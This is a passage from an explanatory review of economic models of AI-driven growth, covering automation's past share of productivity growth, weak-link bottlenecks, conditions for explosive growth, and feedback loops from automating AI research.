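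They then estimate what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, with machines improving at the tasks they already did but never taking on new ones. American private business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. Tractors and telephone exchanges would have kept getting cheaper and taken a shrinking share of spending, while clerks still did the payroll by hand. Stopping automation in 1987 instead removes 57% of later TFP growth in motor vehicle manufacturing and 50% in both retail and software.

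The 87% is meant as a minimum, which holds only if the tasks that firms automated used at least as much labour as the average task they left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are easy for machines, while walking and seeing are difficult for them. A task that people do slowly takes a lot of labour, so firms have good reason to automate it early.

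The loss also varies with σ, from 57% when σ is 0.1 to 134% when σ is 0.5. A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. That is hard to believe, because the same accounting implies that people, together with every other source of productivity apart from machines, got worse by at least 0.9% a year. After 73 years they would be about half as productive at the same tasks. So either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT overstated how much firms had automated.

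The results are sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. If the true rate was half that estimate, machines would do about 64% of tasks today instead of 81%, and the minimum advantage of machines over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper doesn't estimate the lost growth in that case, but its formula would put the minimum close to zero. It is hard to say whether 64% or 81% is more accurate, partly because the answer depends on how finely the list divides each kind of work. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in their results. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

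### Two simulations of the future

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve machines a great deal and people slightly. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, output rises and more money goes into research, which improves machines further. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. Jones and Tonetti assume, based on their own judgement, that people improve by 0.5% a year.

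The first simulation assumes AI continues the historical trend, with machines improving as they have in private business since 1950. Growth accelerates, but GDP per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. The figure was 19% in the January draft and 15% in Jones's May 2026 slides, so the exact number matters less than the fact that it is small in all three versions.

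Jones and Tonetti run this simulation with three assumptions about the distant future:

- Machines eventually do every task. Growth then explodes, and all income goes to the owners of capital.
- People always do the last 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, and all income goes to workers.
- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays near 37%, and growth keeps rising slowly for a very long time.

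The three paths look almost identical for about 75 years, so people could not tell from ordinary growth statistics during this century which of these economies they were living in.

In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% (13% in the May slides) by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can do every task, but growth eventually collapses if people have to do the last 3%.

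This simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so 2060 is better read as forty years after machines throughout the economy start to improve like computers, whenever that may be. "Slow" is relative, since income doubles about every seven years at 10% annual growth.

A number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ determines which simulations explode. It measures how strongly progress feeds on itself, and Φ − 1 plays the same role as ε in the formula for hyperbolic growth. They approximate it from the data as

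Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth rate of output

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Values for private business give (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or roughly one. The exact figure in the simulation is 0.95, compared with 2.06 for the computer industry. Growth explodes if the figure is above one and settles at a constant rate if it is below one, though the latter may hold only if the human share of tasks shrinks without ever reaching zero.

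The cautious simulation narrowly avoids explosive growth. Its growth rate converges extremely slowly to a constant 19% a year. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the approximation increases Φ to 1.3, which makes growth explosive. Even then, with ε at 0.3 and growth starting at 2%, income would take about 167 years to become infinite.

Weak links also slow the faster simulation. With ε at 1.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, output reaches infinity in 23 years under the simple hyperbolic formula. In the full model, this takes about 40 years, because output can't take off until machines can do the tasks that are hardest to automate.

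Even so, Jones says in the May slides that he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that harm could come sooner than the benefits.

### Work when machines can do everything

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can do all economically valuable work, so no weak link permanently depends on humans. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't require. Energy production would be a bottleneck, but live theatre probably would not.

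As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but output then grows with computing power, and people's work becomes a tiny part of the total. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If machines able to replace an accountant rented for $30,000 a year, no firm would pay an accountant much more than that. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, though wages need not fall that far.

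The opposite happens in Jones and Tonetti's economy in which people always do the last 3% of tasks. There, scarcity makes human work so valuable that workers end up with all the income. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (Benjamin Jones, 2026) similarly argues that falling prices and the remaining bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. That may hold for a long time, but in Restrepo's model it stops once there is enough computing power to handle the bottlenecks too. Restrepo's paper describes where such an economy ends up but doesn't forecast when.

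### Does AI break the historical pattern?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", and that its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Among other additions, he suggests digital labour. A firm can't quickly create more trained engineers, but it can buy more computing power and run more copies of an AI system that does engineering. In his version, machines, people and digital workers can all do a given task, and the stock of digital workers grows through investment.

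The model already treats digital labour as capital, because firms accumulate it by investing and it can replace people in a task. If digital workers can do every task, the result is the full-automation case. If they can do only cognitive tasks, physical work still limits output. Digital labour could, however, speed up automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over tasks gradually, one after another, whereas an AI system that learned to do most office work would take over a large part of the economy at once. At σ = 0.3, the gain from that would be between the 19% and the 78% in the table, with further growth depending on robots.

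Coey also points out that in the model new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, while real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. They would have a strong incentive to, because the tasks that machines can't do absorb a growing share of spending. Research could also remove some of those tasks. One of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that will stay human for decades is helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, and a drug that prevented dementia would make much of that work unnecessary. Still, firms have long had the same incentive, and the historical automation rate already includes the results of their efforts. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to solve, not just more profitable to solve.

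A more serious weakness is how the model treats jobs that people and machines do together. In the model, a better computer doesn't make a person more productive at a task that only people do. A nurse who uses AI to write up notes fits the model if note-taking counts as a separate task, because automating it frees time for patients. But a nurse who spots an infection earlier because an AI system suggested a test has become better at the human task itself. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers a richer model, in which people can do each step of a job alone or with AI's help, or leave a run of consecutive steps entirely to AI. A firm may then automate a step that a person does better, because handing work back and forth is costly. Small improvements in AI can have little effect until one makes it possible to automate a whole run of steps, and then the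 effect can be large.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give a rough idea of how much joint work could matter. If AI made people improve by 1.5% a year instead of 0.5%, long-run growth in the economy with permanent human tasks would triple, but only to 1.5%. In the economy where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.3, which is enough for explosive growth, but the explosion would again be more than a century away. Joint work therefore changes long-run growth considerably but has little effect over the next few decades, unless AI improves people's work far faster than this.

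Faster automation would have a much larger effect in the near term. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of the model but expects robots to do general-purpose work about as well as people by around 2030, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. When capital's share of income is stable, output per person in the model grows at roughly the rate at which people improve plus the automation rate divided by 1−σ. At σ = 0.3, 30% growth therefore requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the historical rate. After ten years at that pace, people would do 2% or 3% of the tasks they did in 1950.

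History gives little sign of such a jump. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automation rate for private business has slowed slightly since 2000, although in software it has risen to more than 4% a year. In his slides, Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

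Bayesian Investor replies that the data are too old to settle the matter. Jones and Tonetti's figures end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that learn many different tasks could have had much effect on the economy. The blogger relies instead on findings by METR, a research organisation, that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. The point about the data is fair, but the assumption about physical work is much weaker, because robots have to handle conditions such as wet floors and old wiring, and firms have to manufacture every unit. Bayesian Investor considers these mostly ordinary hardware engineering problems and cites recent progress in robot dexterity.

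The disagreement is thus mainly about robots and timing. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will exist after 2030, but expects most of them to be things like energy supply. Human labour would then no longer be the scarce input, so how easily other tasks can replace human ones would hardly matter for growth.

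## The case for explosive growth from automated production

If machines could do every job in production, including making more machines, an economy could build its own labour. Capital would then no longer run into diminishing returns for lack of workers, so output would rise in proportion to it:

Y = B · K

Here B is how much a unit of capital produces in a year.

Suppose capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so that B is 0.4. The economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Growth is then

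0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03

or 3% a year. If the machines become twice as productive, B rises to 0.8 and growth to 11% a year. Unlike in the Solow model, growth then stays at the higher rate without any further inventions, as long as people keep investing a fifth of output.

People might not save enough to sustain explosive growth. If investment fell to 10% of output, growth would drop back to 3%. Highly productive machines earn a high return, which rewards saving but also makes savers richer, so they have less need to save. Trammell and Korinek conclude that saving could rise or fall. But they show that if the machines keep improving, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating unless people become much less willing to postpone spending as they get richer.

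### What a singularity would need

If B rises by 2% every year instead of doubling once, output grows 2 percentage points faster than capital, and both growth rates keep rising.

| Years from now | B | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 3% | 5% |
| 35 | 0.8 | 11% | 13% |
| 70 | 1.6 | 27% | 29% |
| 105 | 3.2 | 59% | 61% |

Even so, output is finite at every date. A singularity requires B to improve faster as the economy grows, for example because a richer economy does more research.

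Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how strong this feedback has to be. In their example, an economy doubles its machines and its research spending, which can buy everything that research needs. If ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, technology ends up about 25% better. Twice as many machines with 25% better technology produce 2.5 times as much. Because output more than doubles, the economy can double its inputs again in less time, so growth is hyperbolic.

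The argument still holds if machines have some diminishing returns. If output rises with K^d instead of K, growth is hyperbolic as long as d is above 0.68. Machines also don't have to replace scientists. In Trammell and Korinek's equations, once machines can do all production, equipment only has to contribute something to research.

### Getting to full automation

An economy could reach this point without any further progress in robotics. Trammell and Korinek suppose that firms can already build a robot able to replace a worker, but that it costs too much. As firms accumulate equipment, wages rise while the robot's price stays the same, so buying the robot eventually becomes profitable. If labour earns two thirds of income and capital one third, a worker earns twice as much as the capital per worker does. A robot is therefore a good investment once it costs less than twice the capital per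 worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or $424,000 per worker, which implies a threshold of about $850,000. A robot that wore out faster than the average building or machine would have to be cheaper. Even so, the threshold is high enough to suggest that the main obstacle is robots' limited abilities rather than their cost.

Automating only part of production would have a much smaller effect. If robots could build other robots but couldn't cook, teach or look after the sick, capital could multiply rapidly while consumption still depended on human work. If machines were poor substitutes for people in those services, the services would be the weak links, and consumption would grow only as fast as people became more productive.

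### Land, energy and physical limits

Nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek therefore add a fixed natural resource to the model, and assume that it always earns the same share of income. As in the Solow model with a constant workforce, long-run growth is then

growth of TFP / (1 − capital's share of income)

With TFP growing by 1% a year and capital earning a third of income, this gives growth of 1.5% a year. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so machines that replaced all labour would earn about 95%, and growth would rise to 20% a year. Growth would settle at that rate, so it wouldn't be explosive in the strict sense, but it would be about 13 times faster than 1.5%. If a larger economy also produced better technology, growth would be hyperbolic again, because capital's share of 0.95 is well above the threshold of 0.68.

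This result depends on the resource share staying small. At 20%, the same formula gives growth of only 5% a year. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land and energy, the resource share keeps rising as machines multiply, and the economy eventually grows only as fast as resource efficiency improves. Trammell and Korinek note that studies often find energy hard to replace in the short term but easier over longer periods. They expect growth to accelerate for a considerable time before resources become a serious constraint.

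Land and energy supplies also leave some room for growth. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the ground as people use. Erdil and Besiroglu add that buildings and roads cover about 1.5% of habitable land, so built-up land could expand more than sixtyfold, although most of the rest is covered by farmland, forest and similar land. If output grew 30% a year and land use became no more efficient, that expansion would take 16 years. Land and energy are therefore more likely to end a period of very fast growth than to prevent it, provided firms can build solar farms and power lines as fast as everything else.

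Energy efficiency would probably improve. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that a desktop computer uses roughly ten trillion times less energy per calculation than ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. But physical tasks such as lifting a tonne of bricks to the tenth floor have less room for improvement, because they take a minimum amount of energy that no invention can reduce.

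### The historical argument

Davidson's argument that a growing population once made growth accelerate has an older, more formal version in the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population since one million BC. In the model, population rises in step with technology. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, so population also grows twice as fast. This is hyperbolic growth, with ε equal to one.

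Trammell and Korinek point out that the equations are the same as for a fully automated economy with limited land, except that people take the place of machines. They describe long-run population growth as roughly hyperbolic, citing a 2020 analysis by David Roodman.

Critics such as Ben Garfinkel doubt that the ancient data are reliable and that a smooth acceleration fits them well. Two abrupt jumps in growth, when farming and then industry arrived, would leave a fairly similar record. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this debate reasonable, and also give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than population size. They still think the population theory fits the evidence well overall, because it also explains why growth stopped accelerating when birth rates fell in the twentieth century.

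That episode is also a reason for caution, because population growth became a new bottleneck as growth rates rose about thirtyfold since the agricultural era. Extrapolating from this case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth accelerates tenfold again, though a single case can't support a precise number. They then lower the figure because they can't identify a likely candidate that would limit growth soon enough, but people in 1900 might have had just as much trouble predicting the fall in birth rates.

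### Nordhaus's tests

In a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs that economic growth had begun to accelerate. He defines "singularity" as growth above 20% a year, not infinite output.

In his model, machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people. He assumes a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year, and an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of 1.25. Growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because people still add something that machines don't, even though their share of income falls towards zero.

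He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods with rapidly falling prices, which would raise overall growth. Data on 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 showed a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then tested six signs of acceleration in production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks three of them and nine other indicators. The table compares his findings with the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, as updated on 1 July 2026.

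| Sign of acceleration | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines easily replace labour (σ above one) | Unclear; σ is close to one | Not tracked; hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth is rising | No; it peaked in the 1950s | No change from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a point a year since 2000 | Still rising |
| Capital is rising relative to output | No | Not tracked; could move either way |
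| Information technology is a growing share of capital | Yes | Still rising |
| Official data miss rapid productivity growth | No sign of it outside the technology industry | Not tracked; no regular data |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and in his simulation growth passes 20% at that level. Information technology's share of capital would take more than a century to reach that level.

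In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objects that the tests use little data, from a short period, and rely on an opinionated model. A straight line is also a poor way to project a process that is supposed to speed up. The capital–output test may also point in the wrong direction. In the Y = BK example, doubling the productivity of machines lowers the ratio of capital to output from 2.5 to 1.25. The Stanford group left this test out for much the same reason.

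Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's analysis to 2025 doesn't change his conclusions. The Stanford group also sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rates the evidence as strong for two of its 12 indicators, mild for four and neutral for six. But an indicator can be rated strong without speeding up, because the group compares each one with its level in 2010. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have risen slowly for decades without speeding up.

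The tracker's most direct measure of the Y = BK mechanism is an estimate of how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. If machines could make more machines without people, the share would be 100%. It is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet that machines have begun to do this. That doesn't rule it out, because the share might not move until robots capable of general factory work go on sale.

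### How much would digital workers cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu, like Davidson, define explosive growth as growth above 30% a year. They give three arguments for it. The first relies on the feedback between output and technology. The second is that even a single wave of automation could raise output so much that growth would be explosive while the wave lasted. The third requires only enough cheap AI workers, without any new technology.

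In this third argument the economy can invest in either equipment or AI workers. The authors estimate that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. To find the cost, they start with an estimate that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At the hardware prices they use, that much computing power costs about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough.

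The estimate is fragile, because if matching a person takes ten times more computing power than assumed, the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would make up the tenfold difference in a little over eight years. A bigger problem is that they leave out the cost of robot bodies. Adding the price they give for an industrial welding robot, about $100,000, to the cost of each AI worker raises the necessary investment to 83% of output, which no society would accept. Robots would have to become much cheaper, or each would have to work long enough hours to replace several people. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work, which doesn't need robots, than for the whole economy.

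### Regulation and delay

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections. They think five are unlikely to prevent explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs such as land, slow automation, AI too unreliable to deploy widely, and official statistics that miss the growth. They think the other four are very unlikely to do so: research proving harder than expected, people preferring human-made goods, the failure of earlier technologies to accelerate growth, and physical limits.

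Despite these ratings, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI that can do most or all work. The two judgements are compatible because if each of the five stronger objections had an independent 13% chance of being right, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one was right. In fact the objections are related, since AI that was good at solving problems would help with several bottlenecks at once.

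They argue that how long automation takes matters more than the size of the gain. A ten-thousandfold increase in output means growth of about 12% a year if it is spread over 80 years, and about 30% a year if it is spread over 35. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest that full automation could take once AI has begun to affect growth noticeably. They also expect most of the gain to come late, when machines take over the last bottlenecks.

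On regulation, they mention that Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The authors expect countries to have an even stronger incentive to adopt AI, partly for military reasons. But the British example is about stopping a technology from spreading abroad, whereas regulation at home could slow growth without banning anything. For example, a law that required a doctor to approve every treatment would make doctors a weak link.

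In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) puts more weight on these ordinary frictions. Data centres need permits, and firms have to reorganise. Tractors took 20 years to spread from America's Wheat Belt to its Corn Belt. Rinehart says explosive growth would require every business and consumer to adapt without friction.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a delay of several years between investment and new capacity slows growth only slightly. They find that delays would prevent explosive growth only if they kept the capital stock from expanding by about 30% a year. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest, but it could copy existing factories from elsewhere and draw on hundreds of millions of farm workers to staff them. An automated economy would also have plenty of labour, but it would have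 to grow twice as fast as China did at its peak while using machines that nobody had built before.

Rinehart has a better argument, which he quotes from the economist Matt Clancy. Growth of 20% a year for ten years would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and economists did not design their models for growth that fast. Simplifications that are harmless at 2% growth may not be at 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a reason not to be confident in either direction.

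### Putting AI development inside the model

In most of these models, capable AI simply arrives. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, instead tries to explain its arrival. It has three linked parts:

- Spending on chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software.
- Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, and how many digital workers are available to do them.
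- Digital workers, people and other capital produce output, part of which goes back into AI.

The model includes several features that slow growth. Building chips or factories faster costs more per unit, users can add a fixed resource such as land, and tasks that AI can't yet do limit output. Users also choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force.

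According to Trammell and Korinek, Epoch AI's *GATE* model suggests that AI could do nearly all research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth, though they describe some of its elements as speculative. Epoch AI presents *GATE* as a tool for exploring scenarios and lists what it leaves out. It assumes that training data never runs short, that manual and mental tasks don't differ, and that no new tasks arise for people. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximise people's long-run consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop, while real investors don't. An optional setting adds this uncertainty, which is likely to slow investment. These omissions probably make growth too fast, but the model also leaves out improvements in technology outside AI, which has the opposite effect.

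The central input in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) is data, which *GATE* leaves out. In the paper's model, doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, as when a taxi company records its drivers to train a self-driving car. Whether machines eventually take over every task depends partly on how easily tasks can replace one another. If tasks are poor substitutes, the economy has to keep doing even the ones that machines do badly, so it keeps collecting data on them and machines catch up. If tasks are good substitutes, capital may concentrate in the few where data is already plentiful, and people keep doing the rest. Even then, machines take over every task in the long run if data from each task also helps with related tasks, and these links connect the whole economy.

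With a fixed amount of capital, this process is slow because the share of tasks that people do shrinks only as a power of time. If that share were proportional to 1/t, for example, each halving would take as long as all the time before it. But when the economy can also build more capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date, while wages stagnate. Farboodi and colleagues show that this happens even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly.

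The result weakens Nordhaus's first test. Machines and labour can be poor substitutes in the economy as a whole for a long time before growth explodes, so an elasticity below one today wouldn't rule out an explosion later. The result also reverses the usual role of weak links, since the need for every task pushes machines to learn all of them. But the model assumes that machines can learn any task from enough data and that data never goes out of date. If caring for a patient or repairing an old house requires something that no recording captures, people keep that work, and it limits growth as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model.

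## The case for explosive growth from automated research

Research employs a small part of the workforce, but the whole economy uses its results. Automating research might therefore change growth long before machines could do every job in production. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the mid-1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

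Whether that follows depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Write S for the quality of AI software, and suppose the software does all the work of improving itself:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Aghion, Jones and Jones examined Good's claim with an equation of this kind. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β), which is the formula for hyperbolic growth with −β in place of ε. Growth therefore accelerates only if β is negative. Starting from 1, S becomes infinite after two units of time if β is −0.5, but reaches only 36 after ten units if β is 0.5.

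A negative β sounds odd, since ideas usually get harder to find. But β in this equation combines two opposing forces, which the ideas production function separates. Suppose that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to S, and

growth rate of S = δ · S^(λ−βS)

where βS measures how fast software ideas get harder to find. Good's β is therefore βS − λ. It is negative if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder problems slow it down. If λ is one, this means that βS has to be below one.

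### A loop through the whole economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add the rest of the economy. In their model, the amount of AI labour depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing each dollar buys, and how much work the software gets out of that computing. AI labour can increase its own supply in four ways:

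- In software research, it gets more work out of each chip.
- In hardware research, it makes each dollar buy more computing.
- In all other research, it raises TFP, and a richer economy can buy more chips.
- In the production of goods and services, it raises output directly, which also pays for more chips.

Growth is explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over: fY in the production of goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in all other research. Each β measures how fast ideas get harder to find in its field, with λ set to one. As before, α is capital's share of income and 1−α is labour's.

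The left-hand side is the percentage by which the feedback eventually raises AI labour again after an initial 1% rise. Suppose AI does 30% of software research. The basic model combines tasks in Cobb–Douglas form, so 1% more AI labour means 0.3% more research effort. Software then improves until new ideas are hard enough to find to cancel out the extra effort, at which point software is 0.3/βS percent better. Hardware works in the same way.

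AI labour used in other research eventually raises TFP by fA/βA percent. Output rises by more, because investment catches up as in the Solow model, and the full effect is the TFP gain divided by labour's share. AI labour used in production at first raises output by only (1−α)·fY percent, since part of output comes from ordinary capital, but the increase reaches fY percent once investment has caught up.

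If the four effects of a 1% increase in AI labour add up to 0.5%, the next round of feedback adds 0.25%, the one after that 0.125%, and AI labour ends up 2% higher in total. If they add up to more than 1%, each round is larger than the one before.

Davidson and his co-authors put βS at about 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1, based on how much research effort past progress took in each field. With a labour share of 0.6, the condition gives these results:

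| Workers' tasks that AI takes over | Production | Software | Hardware | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% everywhere | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All other research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

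So growth becomes explosive once AI does a little over 13% of workers' tasks everywhere, or just over 20% of hardware research and nothing else. Fully automating software research alone is a borderline case, because the total is 1.11 if βS is 0.9 but 0.91 if βS is 1.1.

Hardware matters so much because a βH of 0.2 means that each doubling of research effort has come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. A given share of hardware research therefore counts five times as much as the same share of production, and about nine times as much as the same share of other research. In their column about the paper, the economists write that hardware research counts ten times as much as production, but with these values ten is roughly the ratio to other research. If ideas in hardware became as hard to find as they are in software, the 13% threshold would rise to 28%.

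Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate.

They also run a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The result depends on that 5%, because automating software research alone would only just reach the threshold. Most of what the 5% adds comes from hardware. The column calls the simulation an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation and notes that it leaves out bottlenecks.

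### How demanding is 13%?

Automating 13% of tasks is a bigger change than it sounds. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, machines that do 13% of workers' tasks earn 13% of what workers would have earned, or about 8% of national income. Having a chatbot help with 13% of tasks would fall far short of this level of automation.

A stronger reason for doubt is that growth has not exploded even though, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines have taken over about 70% of the tasks that people in American business still did in 1950. Under Cobb–Douglas, workers' share of income would also have fallen by about 70%, but it has fallen far less. This suggests that tasks are harder to substitute for one another than the basic model assumes. It does not refute the idea of a research loop, because most of those machines did no research.

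Aghion and his co-authors studied a narrower loop, in which capital helps with research in general and better technology leads to more capital. This loop corresponds to the last term of the condition alone. With today's labour share, that term reaches only 0.54 even if machines do all the research outside software and hardware, so the loop fades. It can become explosive if machines also take over most of production, because that shrinks labour's share, which is in the denominator. With capital's share of income at 0.68 and βA at 3.1, the term is almost exactly one, which is where Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 comes from.

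The newer model reaches the threshold much sooner because it has separate terms for AI research. An economist who treats all research as one activity, and assumes that ideas get harder to find at the average rate, will miss the two fields where extra effort seems to bring the largest gains.

### Weak links in research

If σ is below one, the shares in the condition shrink as AI labour becomes plentiful. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a field of research and σ is 0.5. When AI and human labour are equally plentiful, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.5%. When AI labour is nine times as plentiful as human labour, another 1% raises research effort by only 0.1%, and at 99 times, by only 0.01%. The field's f in the condition has effectively fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, although AI still does half the tasks.

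This is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasise full automation. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. In the example, if AI labour becomes a hundred times more plentiful, the proportion of tasks that only people can do has to fall from 50% to 9% to keep the effective share at 0.5. At σ = 0.3, it has to fall to 4%.

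When the tasks people still do are the bottleneck, research effort can grow no faster than the automation rate divided by 1−σ, much the same limit that applies to output in Jones and Tonetti's model. At the historical automation rate and σ = 0.3, that limit is only about 2.4% a year. An explosion requires research effort to grow ever faster, so automation must keep accelerating too. The argument for an explosion therefore depends on AI automating research tasks much faster than earlier machines automated office and factory work.

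Research could still speed up enormously without exploding. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends mainly on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how the first and last of these interact. As in production, if AI had no limits at its tasks and the people it replaced were equally useful at the others, research effort would rise by a factor of

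(1 / human share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of research tasks AI can do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

These are upper limits. More productive AI brings a field closer to its limit, but with diminishing returns. If AI does half the tasks, σ is 0.5 and AI labour is nine times as plentiful as human labour, research effort is 3.6 times its level before automation. Even infinite AI labour would add only another 11%. At that point, automating one more task would raise research effort more than making AI faster at the tasks it already does.

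At σ = 0.3, AI that could do 90% of all research tasks would multiply research effort by up to 27. If ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, this would eventually raise the level of technology about threefold, which would take more than a century at 1% growth a year. The gain would happen only once, but AI that produced it within 20 or 30 years would meet the definition of transformative AI, even though growth would not approach a singularity.

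Bottlenecks also differ between fields. Oettl (2026) points out in the slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that testing a new drug or chip requires physical processes, whereas almost every stage of software development happens on a computer. An AI system can write, run and correct a program thousands of times without waiting for a laboratory. This makes software the most likely field for a fast feedback loop, although training and testing new AI models still take a great deal of computing power.

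### More AI researchers or better ones

Most models of automated AI research treat researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord (2026) similarly argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model in which software only becomes more efficient describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He regards such a model as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

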